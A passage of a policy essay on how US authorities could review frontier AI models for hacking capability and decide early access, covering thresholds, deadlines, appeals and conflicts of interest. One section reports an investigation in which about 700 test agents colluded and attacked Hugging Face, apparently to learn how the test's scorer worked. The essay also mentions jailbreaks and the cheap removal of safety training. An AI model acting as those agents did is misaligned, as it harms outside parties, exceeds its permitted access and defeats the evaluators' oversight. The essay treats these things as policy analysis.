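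Drug fees are a useful precedent in another way. Congress introduced them in 1992 so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2001 the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen by about half. Fees make a regulator depend on the companies it regulates, but they also protect it from Congress's tendency to create duties without funding them.

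Higher salaries could raise the estimate a lot. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer commands about $1 million a year, while ordinary federal pay is capped just below $200,000. Paying all 130 technical staff $1 million would raise the budget to about $190 million. Thomas thinks Congress would never allow that for civil servants, and sees this as a reason to prefer an industry body. But the accounting board in the table has paid its chair more than $600,000, even though the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. Congress could set up an AI body the same way, which would allow higher salaries without giving AI companies any seats.

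Even a well-funded body would struggle when launches come close together. Sixty-five testers could handle about four reviews at once, so a fifth company that finished a model in the same six weeks would have to wait, or would release it untested if the law let developers go ahead after a deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long it takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it. Congress could use those figures to see when the body needed more staff, before developers began launching models it hadn't had time to test.

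## What public criteria could govern release and early access?

A body with 65 testers could review about 32 models a year, so someone must first decide which ones. The law needs one set of rules for which models get a review and what standards they must meet before release, and another for who may use a model early.

### Which models to review

Most laws and bills start with training compute, because a developer can calculate it in advance and an official can check the sum without running the model. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

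operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Training a model with one trillion parameters on the same text takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so that model would be covered. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 would cover both. However, many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, training it would take only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the American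 threshold.

Developers then train the model further, often through reinforcement learning, which lets it attempt tasks and rewards success. If the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model added hacking exercises using a tenth as much compute as the original run, the total would rise to 6.6 × 10^25 operations, still well under the line, but the model might become far better at breaking into computers. California counts this later training toward the total, but the developer could still add 4 × 10^25 operations, two thirds of the original run, before reaching the line.

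*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run a model have both become more important relative to the first stage of training. A model can make up for less training by reasoning longer or trying a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. None of the regimes it compares imposes any duty based on computing power used after training.

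A separate limit on later training might help, but it would be hard to set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which would ban training above 10^24 operations and later training above 10^23. Their outright bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, so even people who want a hard limit disagree by up to a factor of a thousand.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, in two years a threshold that only the largest model crosses today would cover models trained with a sixteenth of the compute used for the leading ones. Governments also rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

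A spending rule is harder to evade, because few companies can build a frontier lab without spending billions. It applies to the company, so it can cover models the company never sells. But it doesn't identify which models are dangerous, and it misses a small lab that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model.

Tested capability is the criterion closest to what the public cares about. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would use compute only as a minimum threshold and use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which models need the tightest access controls. But no one knows whether such a rule covers a model until someone has tested it, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. RUSI notes that the labs admit many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real attacks.

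The form of release could also trigger a review, but the White House has reportedly used it as a reason for exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the August framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. There is a case for the exemption, since open models trail closed ones and a review would slow American developers while Chinese models came out unreviewed. But a blanket exemption would cover even an open-weight model stronger than anything else available, and it would let a developer avoid an awkward review by publishing the weights. A better exemption would cover only open-weight models that are no more dangerous than what people can already download.

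| Trigger | When the developer knows it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training ends | Skill from better methods, later training or longer reasoning |
| Developer's spending | Usually before training starts | Small labs that build on other companies' models |
| Tested capability | After testing | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Form of release | When it plans a launch | Models the company keeps to itself |

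*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and spending also works best as a screen. A model could go to a short automated test if its training used more than 10^26 operations, if its developer had more than $1 billion in AI spending, or if it built on a model already under review. Only models that scored high enough on the test would get a full six-week review. Developers would repeat the short test after substantial further training. Many harmless models from the biggest companies would have to be tested, but a short test would be a small burden for those companies.

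### What a covered model should have to show

Crossing the capability line shouldn't block a release by itself. The reviewer should first assess marginal risk, or how much the model adds to what attackers can already use. In the Fable 5 jailbreak, by Anthropic's account, the model added very little.

The reviewer should then test the safeguards in the form the developer plans to release. If the model will be hosted, the reviewer should try to get around them through the chat window or API. If the weights will be open, the reviewer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards altogether. *MAIAM* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200.

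Officials who want a delay should also name the defenders who will have the model in the meantime and say what they expect those defenders to fix.

De Mooy would require each review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal authority. Each outcome would need written reasons tied to published standards. Because the list is closed, a review could not end with a phone call asking the company to hold off for now.

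### Models a company keeps to itself

All of this assumes that a developer plans to release something. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. (METR's investigators didn't have records of everything and relied on AI tools to read most of what they had, so the numbers are approximate.)

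OpenAI reported that an internal research prototype, which it did not intend to release, was mainly responsible. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, only days after the administration had reportedly approved its broad launch. But OpenAI had turned off the safeguards included in the customer version, so a review of the product would have revealed little about this use.

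The SAFE AI Act's requirement of government testing before internal use is closer to what this case needed, but here the testing itself was dangerous. A better rule would apply earlier. Before turning off a model's safeguards and giving it tools, a large developer would have to show that the test environment could contain the model and that someone would quickly notice an escape. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until July 19, about a week after the attack. A spending trigger suits this rule because the company would know it was covered before building the model.

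Agents also need to be tested together. METR found that the agents did things together that they could not have done alone. De Mooy warns that current rules apply to individual models, while more of the risk now comes from systems of models working together.

### Publishing the line but not the test

The June order classified both the test and the threshold, but the government doesn't have to keep both secret. Export rules have long included public numerical limits while officials kept their assessment methods classified, as De Mooy notes. Encryption products have faced extra controls when their keys were longer than 56 bits. For advanced chips, one of the main limits is a score of 4,800 for "total processing performance", which an engineer can calculate from the design.

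Companies design products to get around published limits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections, and Commerce took a year to rewrite the rule. This is a real drawback of published limits, but everyone could see the loophole and argue about how to close it.

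A model's ability to hack can't be inferred from its design, so the government would have to publish a unit of measurement along with any threshold. A hypothetical rule might cover any model that can build working exploits for at least 20% of serious flaws in widely used software, with its safeguards off and $1,000 of computing power per flaw. Officials would publish the types of flaws, the tools allowed, the scoring method and a practice set. They would keep the flaws used in the test secret, because developers could train models on them and attackers could exploit any that were unpatched. They would also keep secret any intelligence about what foreign governments can do.

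A result near the line would still be uncertain. If a model succeeds on 26 of 100 secret flaws, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 17% to 35%. If it had the same success rate on 500 flaws, the range would narrow to between 22% and 30%, entirely above the line.

The NSA now helps set the benchmark and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the classified tests and report to the NSA, which would keep the final decision. Liu also includes "undetermined" among the possible test results. Such a result should lead to more testing within a fixed time. Otherwise, officials could use it to hold a model indefinitely.

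Publishing the cutoff would also help developers who aren't briefed privately. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed its framework. If the framework does exempt them, they have had to learn this from anonymous sources.

### Criteria for early access

The rules for who gets early access are even less clear. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access and found no published rule for joining them.

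In 2021 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to share information with companies, but it never published clear criteria for membership. The agency's own advisory committee later told it to explain how organizations could join. The Federation of American Scientists memo lists nine companies from the first cohort, and five of them (Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Anthropic's Glasswing. They are sensible choices because so many people use their products, but without written criteria, whoever is choosing tends to think first of the same well-connected companies.

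Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria after a public comment period. An applicant would need a record of significant contributions to a critical infrastructure sector, a specific use for the model, and enough security to protect its access. It would also have to log its activity. Its commercial advantage from early access should "match" the security benefit to the public. A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify an applicant, but it couldn't be the reason the applicant was chosen.

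This is a good start, but two of the criteria would cause trouble. Requiring a record of contributions favors established firms over newcomers. And nobody has a common unit for weighing a security company's extra sales against a safer water supply, so "matching" them would come down to the reviewer's opinion. It would be easier to check what applicants promise to do. A revised set might read:

1. Defensive need: the applicant protects systems that many people depend on, and has the authority and staff to fix what the model finds.
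2. Security practice: its protections are strong enough for the form of access it wants.
3. Public benefit: it will report flaws in shared software to whoever can fix them, and won't hold them back to sell its own product.
4. Conflicts of interest: it discloses its ties to the developer, and anyone with a stake in the result stays out of the decision.
5. Accountability: it logs its use of the model and reapplies every year.

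Ideally, everyone who met these criteria would get access. But each additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely, and computing power may be scarce in the first weeks. The body should therefore also publish an order of priority, based on how many people depend on the applicant and how soon the applicant can install fixes.

### The Select Agent Program

The federal government already runs a system like this for dangerous germs. In 1995 an Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by mail, using a false laboratory letterhead. Congress responded by regulating transfers of such materials, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to possession. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program.

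They publish a list of roughly 60 germs and toxins and must review it at least every two years. The rules set limits on amounts for toxins, so a laboratory can hold up to one gram of ricin without registering. Above that, it must register the material, the work and the rooms where it will happen, and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks every person who will have access, and both the laboratory's registration and each person's approval last at most three years. Transfers between laboratories need prior approval. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, have extra duties, including continuing checks on whether staff are suitable.

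The program's published thresholds, approval for a stated purpose, and checks on individuals as well as institutions would carry over well to AI. A small university can register if it meets the rules, because the program doesn't rank laboratories by importance or limit registration to a favored group.

It has also failed. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax attacker was an Army scientist with authorized access to the bacteria. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that a registered Army laboratory had been sending out live anthrax for years because its method of killing the bacteria didn't always work. Vetting can establish who someone is and whether they have a legitimate purpose, but it can't guarantee good behavior or competence. The developer of a hosted model can at least cut off a user it shouldn't have trusted.

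The rules also made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that the cost per published paper on anthrax or Ebola had risen two- to fivefold after the new laws, although research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. An access program for AI would need to be much faster, since a review lasting several months could outlast the head start.

### Applicants who don't fit neatly

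Small utilities are among the defenders who most need help, but they also have some of the weakest security, so a single security standard would shut many of them out. They could instead get the model's findings without being able to prompt it, or work through a state agency. In June, Anthropic invited states and other government bodies to join a cyber defense group capped at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026).

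Eligibility rules can be simple. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports on a private program in which three organizations offer free tools and training to US utilities with under $100 million in annual revenue. Anyone can check whether a utility meets that limit. The organizers estimate that 97% of utilities do, but the program has room for only 500, so it still needs a way to choose among them.

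Academic researchers often protect no infrastructure, so they would fail the first criterion. They need a separate route based on a defined project, with access in a controlled environment and the freedom to publish safely. *MAIAM* similarly treats access for auditors and outside testers as its own category. Conflicts of interest are subtler for researchers and testers than for companies. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation but accepted free use of the company's models. It also acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgment calls. A disclosure rule should therefore cover both money and dependence on a developer's goodwill.

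Rival developers may run cloud services that hospitals and banks depend on, so excluding them from early access would leave many customers exposed. Their security teams could use the model on their own products, while the people training competing models had no access. Logs would help detect bulk copying of the model's answers. But no current law would force a developer to accept a rival, so some rivals might get only the findings.

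The June 12 letter treated all foreign staff alike. The Select Agent Program instead bars most nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism and checks other foreign scientists individually. A French microbiologist on a work visa can get permission to handle anthrax, but the June letter would have barred the same person from using a public chatbot. Individual checks seem better for AI too, with a longer list of excluded countries if officials can justify one.

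Allied governments use much of the same software as American agencies, so fixes they find can also protect Americans. But allies, like US agencies, may also want a hacking model for spying. An agreement could give allies' cyber defense agencies access if they share the flaws they find and keep the model away from offensive units, but Washington would have trouble verifying the second condition. RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it also regulates them. Allies that want to test a model's safety should apply separately from those that want to use it to defend hospitals.

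### One application from start to finish

Suppose a developer builds a hosted model using 6 × 10^25 operations. This is below the compute threshold, but the model still goes to the short test because the company has spent more than $1 billion on AI. In the test, the model builds exploits for 45 of 100 secret flaws, far above the hypothetical 20% threshold. In the full review, evaluators find that attackers have nothing comparable, and the model gets a limited deployment while defenders patch.

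A nonprofit that handles computer security for 40 small water utilities in Ohio applies for early access. It wants to look for flaws in the software that controls their pumps and to run practice attacks on live equipment.

The utilities serve 300,000 people, which is a strong case for need. But the nonprofit can install fixes at only 28 of them, and it only advises the other 12. It qualifies for early access for its work with the 28, and the others can be included once they agree to act on what it finds.

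Its staff log in with hardware keys and the system records what they do, but nobody monitors it at night. The reviewer decides this is secure enough for searching code on the developer's computers, but not for practice attacks that could shut off someone's water.

On public benefit, the nonprofit agrees to report flaws to the pump software's manufacturer, which supplies many other utilities. One of the nonprofit's board members works for the developer, so she discloses the tie and takes no part in the application. One of its engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa and goes through the same background check as everyone else. If export rules restricted the model for India, he would also need a license from the Commerce Department, because the access program couldn't waive that requirement.

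The nonprofit gets a year's access to search code for 28 utilities and a written explanation of what it would need before running practice attacks. Two reviewers might still disagree about whether to rank it ahead of a regional bank because of the 300,000 people involved, but they would have much less room to disagree about the rest. A large security company with excellent monitoring might do worse under the same rules if it had no authority to fix its customers' systems.

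## How could the deciding body be held to account?

The Ohio nonprofit in that example got a written explanation of what it would need to get wider access, which no official owes an applicant today. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms not briefed on the secret August framework might skip the voluntary review because they know too little about it. More than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

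De Mooy proposes judging any such framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organizations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the government tell the public, and when?

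Public thresholds and entry criteria would answer the questions about coverage and early access. Answering the others would require procedures: a deadline for decisions, a way to appeal them and a duty to report. A body with all of these could still make bad decisions, but outsiders would have some way of finding out.

### When the clock runs out

The June order set a 30-day review period, between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 that some industry officials wanted, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't explain what would justify an extension or what happens if the government hasn't finished by day 30. No law would stop the developer from going ahead with a release, but OpenAI waited for approval before it launched GPT-5.6 widely.

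A fixed review period could start when the developer hands over a working model and its own test results. Officials would have three days to point out anything missing. Without that limit, they could delay the start indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency doesn't respond. Allowing release by default lets risky models through if the agency doesn't have enough testers. But if the default is refusal, the agency can block a model by doing nothing, without ever giving a reason that the developer could challenge.

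This would come up often. Cutting reviews from the six weeks estimated earlier to 30 days would require more testers per review, so a team of 65 could handle only three at once instead of four.

The Environmental Protection Agency has tried both rules on new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a company had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical and could go ahead if it heard nothing. Companies had little reason to volunteer evidence, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so production couldn't start until the agency had ruled. GAO later found that the agency met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022. It has to refund the fee when it is late, but the company still can't start. (The 2016 law also gave the agency more to assess,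 so the new default explains only part of the delay.)

The FDA uses a different default at each stage. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the agency orders a hold, but it can't sell the drug without approval. The looser rule for trials makes sense because a trial involves relatively few people under supervision, and the company can stop it.

De Mooy would make release the default for every AI review. This seems right for hosted models, because the developer can still switch one off if officials missed something, but wrong for the weights of a model far more dangerous than anything people can already download. Those weights should stay unreleased until officials decide, and officials should have perhaps 90 days at most. After that, a judge could order them to decide within a week. They could still refuse release, but they would have to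 sign the refusal and defend it.

### Extensions, conditions and emergency halts

A single 15-day extension would soften either default, as long as a named official had to identify the unfinished test. Officials might get around the limit by asking the developer to agree to a "voluntary" pause. Companies facing a foreign-investment review already withdraw and refile to allow more time for the review. The public statistics should therefore count voluntary pauses as extensions.

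Conditional release is often better than more delay. If testers run out of time to examine one capability, the developer could launch with that capability blocked, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The block would need its own end date; otherwise, officials could leave it in place and never finish the test.

Emergency halts make it safer to treat officials' silence as permission to release a model, because officials can still act on a danger they discover late. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require each emergency order to state what would end it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary of Commerce would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions. In June, by contrast, Anthropic and the Commerce Department spent 18 days negotiating terms that outsiders could not see.

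A short expiry date isn't enough if renewal is easy. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it each year. FRONTIER would require a new finding at each renewal, but the same Secretary would make each one. A stricter rule would let an official issue an order for up to 14 days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

Officials could also set some triggers in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading at a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic. For a hosted model, a published rule might allow an immediate halt for a universal jailbreak but give the developer several days to fix a narrow one. The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks was central to the Fable 5 dispute.

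### Reasons and appeals

De Mooy wants officials to give a developer notice of their decision, the evidence, their reasoning and the standard they applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. The notice would also explain how to get a restriction lifted. The developer could then appeal to a different government authority.

In August five senators asked the administration what chance companies had to rebut its findings. Their letter, in Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), also asked how officials record their informal requests for changes to a model, including requests that raise the prospect of a penalty. A simple rule would address the record-keeping question by making any request to delay, restrict or change a model invalid until an official signs it. A developer could still give in to a request made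 by phone, but the request would break the rule and the developer could report it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose assigning a named person to every important decision and recording objections before the decision, while they can still change it. The public would learn whether anyone had objected but not who, so that junior staff could object safely. The public would also learn how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number is more informative than a count of blocked models, since a body that blocks nothing might be careless or good at getting problems fixed early.

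Naming officials could make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Similarly, an official who expects to be blamed for an attack, but not for a hospital getting the model too late to patch its systems, will tend to delay access. Officials should therefore state in their written reasons which defenders are waiting and how the delay is likely to harm them.

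A developer could appeal first to officials who took no part in the decision, who would have ten days to answer, and then to a federal judge. An applicant refused early access needs a cheaper and faster process, because a small security firm can't afford a lawsuit and the early-access period might end before it won. A second reviewer could check the refusal against the published criteria in a written review, also within ten days. If the developer made the refusal, the reviewer couldn't force it to accept the applicant, but the applicant would at least know whom to challenge.

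### Secret evidence

Some evidence has to stay secret. If an intelligence agency learned of a planned attack by intercepting messages, a full explanation could reveal the interception. But the main questions in June were whether a jailbreak worked and what it unlocked. Officials could have shown Anthropic the full method without revealing who had reported it, and Anthropic's engineers could have tried it.

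When evidence is too sensitive to share even with the developer, a court can hold a closed hearing where a lawyer with a security clearance argues the developer's side. The lawyer usually can't discuss the secret material with the client, so they might miss a technical mistake that the client's engineers would catch. The court could keep a few cleared engineers on call to help the lawyer, which would matter most to companies with no cleared staff.

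The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-known American example of secret review. Its judges decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists in the United States, and they normally hear only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 they rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications, though the court's presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during the court's review. In 2015 Congress set up a panel of cleared outside lawyers to advise the court when a case raises a new or important legal question.

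The judges still missed many errors. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then checked 29 other approved applications against the FBI's files. The FBI couldn't produce the original files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts. The Justice Department later judged nearly all of these problems minor.

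A judge who hears only one side can test the government's argument but has little way to check the facts behind it. An inspector general can check them, but often years later. Secret AI decisions would need a cleared advocate to argue the other side while a halt is in force, and an inspector general to audit a random sample of closed reviews every year. But the inspector general might not be secure in the job. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

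The congressional intelligence committees can see classified material too, but secrecy can leave members unable to use it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, got a briefing on a surveillance program that bypassed the secret court. He couldn't consult staff or experts, and he wrote to the vice president that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. A briefing on a model's hacking scores would be just as hard to judge alone, so members would need cleared technical staff with them.

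Everyone else would depend on unclassified summaries. De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and its basis, along with yearly statistics. Quarterly statistics would be better for models that go out of date in months. A developer may not want rivals to know about an unannounced model, so the body could withhold the developer's name until launch.

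FRONTIER would give the public less than this in one respect, because it exempts verifiers' reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would still have to publish redacted copies. If a company redacted too much, the Under Secretary of Commerce or an attorney general could ask for a review of the redactions, but the bill gives journalists and researchers no right to do so.

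### Favoritism and capture

Federal law already makes it a crime for most executive officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. But the law exempts the president and vice president, so it wouldn't cover the Center for American Progress's example of a president who blocks one company's model while their family has money invested in a competitor. Congress could at least require public disclosure of any such interest whenever a restriction is imposed.

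The law also allows waivers. In 2025 the White House gave one of its own advisers, David Sacks, waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some related investments. The White House itself judged that those investments were too small to affect his work.

It is safer to make officials sell their shares in companies their decisions could affect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a list of companies whose stock many of its employees can't own. A similar list for AI would have to include chipmakers and cloud companies, with an exception for broad index funds. If an engineer hired from a lab holds shares in it that are hard to sell, the engineer should stay out of that lab's cases until the shares are sold.

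Contact logs would make lobbying easier to see. Anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission on most pending rules must file a summary, usually within two business days, and the commission posts it online. A similar log might have shown how Amazon's chief executive came to discuss Fable 5 with officials before the June 12 letter, or who argued for a 14-day review. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were still asking in October about industry's influence on the August framework. The log should also cover calls from the White House, and people should always be able to give an urgent warning first and file the summary afterward.

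Tests and thresholds will need frequent updates, which creates another opportunity for lobbying. In a markup of the OpenAI blueprint, Khan warns that a body able to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the company with the most technical skill. Public comment on major changes would reduce that risk but delay the changes.

Limits on changing jobs can reduce conflicts of interest, but they also make it harder to recruit staff. Federal law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can still work for a company they oversaw and advise its lobbyists. A two-year ban on joining a frontier lab seems reasonable for the few people who approve or block models. Extending the ban to every tester would drive away the people the body most needs, because the country has only about five such labs.

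Published lists of partners would show favoritism more directly than any of these rules. The government objects that the names come from confidential customer lists, and publishing them might also attract thieves who want to reach the model through them. Anthropic named its eleven outside launch partners on the first day of Glasswing, so the danger can't be very great for large companies. The body could publish the number of partners in each sector immediately and their names after 90 days.

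A sunset date would force Congress to review the whole arrangement after, say, four years. De Mooy suggests also requiring reauthorization if officials repeatedly fail to report. This would work well on officials who want to keep their power, but officials who dislike regulation could end the program by not reporting. Only the power to restrict models should lapse, while the duties to test and report continue.

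Sunset clauses can also end programs that Congress wants to keep. In July 2023 the federal program for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired after one senator blocked a quick vote to renew it. Inspections stopped, and the government could no longer screen workers against its terrorist watchlist. If a law on AI access lapsed the same way, officials might well go back to export letters and phone calls.

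### A congressional override

The Center for American Progress raises the possibility of letting Congress override any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use to impose it. It doesn't say how the override would work, and the most obvious version is unconstitutional.

That version would let Congress cancel an order by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's signature. Congress put such "legislative vetoes" into many laws before the Supreme Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the House had voted to reverse the decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which both chambers must approve and the president must have a chance to veto.

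A lawful override would therefore need the signature of the president whose administration had imposed the restriction, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has a similar procedure for foreign arms sales but has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Even with the president's support, the process wouldn't be fast, and a restriction as short as the 18-day Fable 5 shutdown could end before Congress finished.

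Congress could get much of the same effect by passing a law that lets the executive restrict a model for a limited time, with the restriction ending automatically unless Congress passes another law to extend it. This avoids the problem in *Chadha* because the original statute sets the expiry date. The Trade Act of 1974 does this for one kind of emergency tariff, which ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

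For AI, the limit might be 180 days in total, with a guaranteed vote in Congress on any extension so that a few senators couldn't delay it until the restriction expired. Congress might still fail to extend a restriction that was needed, but by then defenders would have had six months to patch their systems, and open-weight models might well have caught up. A long restriction on weights is the hardest case, because weights released after an accidental lapse could not be recalled.

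### One model reviewed under both systems

The hosted model in the earlier example built exploits for 45 of 100 secret flaws. Suppose its developer gives the government access on March 1. A small firm that handles security for 60 rural hospitals in Iowa wants to use the model early. One of Iowa's House members, who doesn't sit on the intelligence committee, wants to know what is happening.

Under the present arrangement, the NSA Director decides on March 1 that the model is covered. The developer learns the result but perhaps not the score. It can decline to take part, but it has no right to contest the finding. The firm and the House member don't know that a review exists.

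Under these procedures, the developer can see that 45% is well above the published threshold of 20% and can ask for a retest on different flaws. A public log shows that a review has begun but doesn't name the model. The House member can ask for a closed briefing.

**The partner list, March 10.** At present the developer sends officials a list of customers, and the officials reply with the names they have cleared. The Iowa firm isn't on the cleared list and can't tell whether the developer left it out or officials removed it. The order gives it no right to appeal. The developer knows which customers officials didn't clear but may not know why. The House member can write a letter but may not get an answer.

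If officials give written reasons, the firm learns that they refused its application because it hadn't shown it could install fixes. It sends in its hospital contracts, and a second reviewer reverses the refusal on March 20. The developer can submit its own evidence of what the firm would do with the model. The House member can see how many health care applicants officials refused that quarter.

The testers are behind schedule at the March 31 deadline. Under current arrangements, an official might phone the developer and ask it to wait. The developer could refuse, but it remembers what happened on June 12. If it agrees, the approved partners wait too, because the government's 30 days come before theirs. Neither the Iowa firm nor the House member hears about the call.

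Under the new rules, a named official signs a 15-day extension because one test of attacks on bank networks is unfinished. The developer can challenge the extension, and everyone else can see it in the log. The Iowa firm has already started work because approved partners don't have to wait for the review to end. If the test still isn't done on April 15, the developer can release the model with that capability blocked.

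In May, an intelligence agency reports that criminals have found a way around the safeguards. At present, Commerce could send another export letter without giving a specific reason. The developer might again shut the model off for everyone, including the Iowa hospitals' security firm, and could challenge the order only on narrow grounds. The House member would probably learn about it from the news.

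Under the procedures, Commerce orders a 14-day halt to public access and states what fix would end it. The developer's engineers get the jailbreak, and a lawyer with a security clearance contests the secret intelligence before a judge. The Iowa firm can keep working because the order doesn't cover vetted defenders, and if it did, the firm could ask for an exemption. The House member gets an unclassified summary with the name of the official who signed the order and the date it expires.
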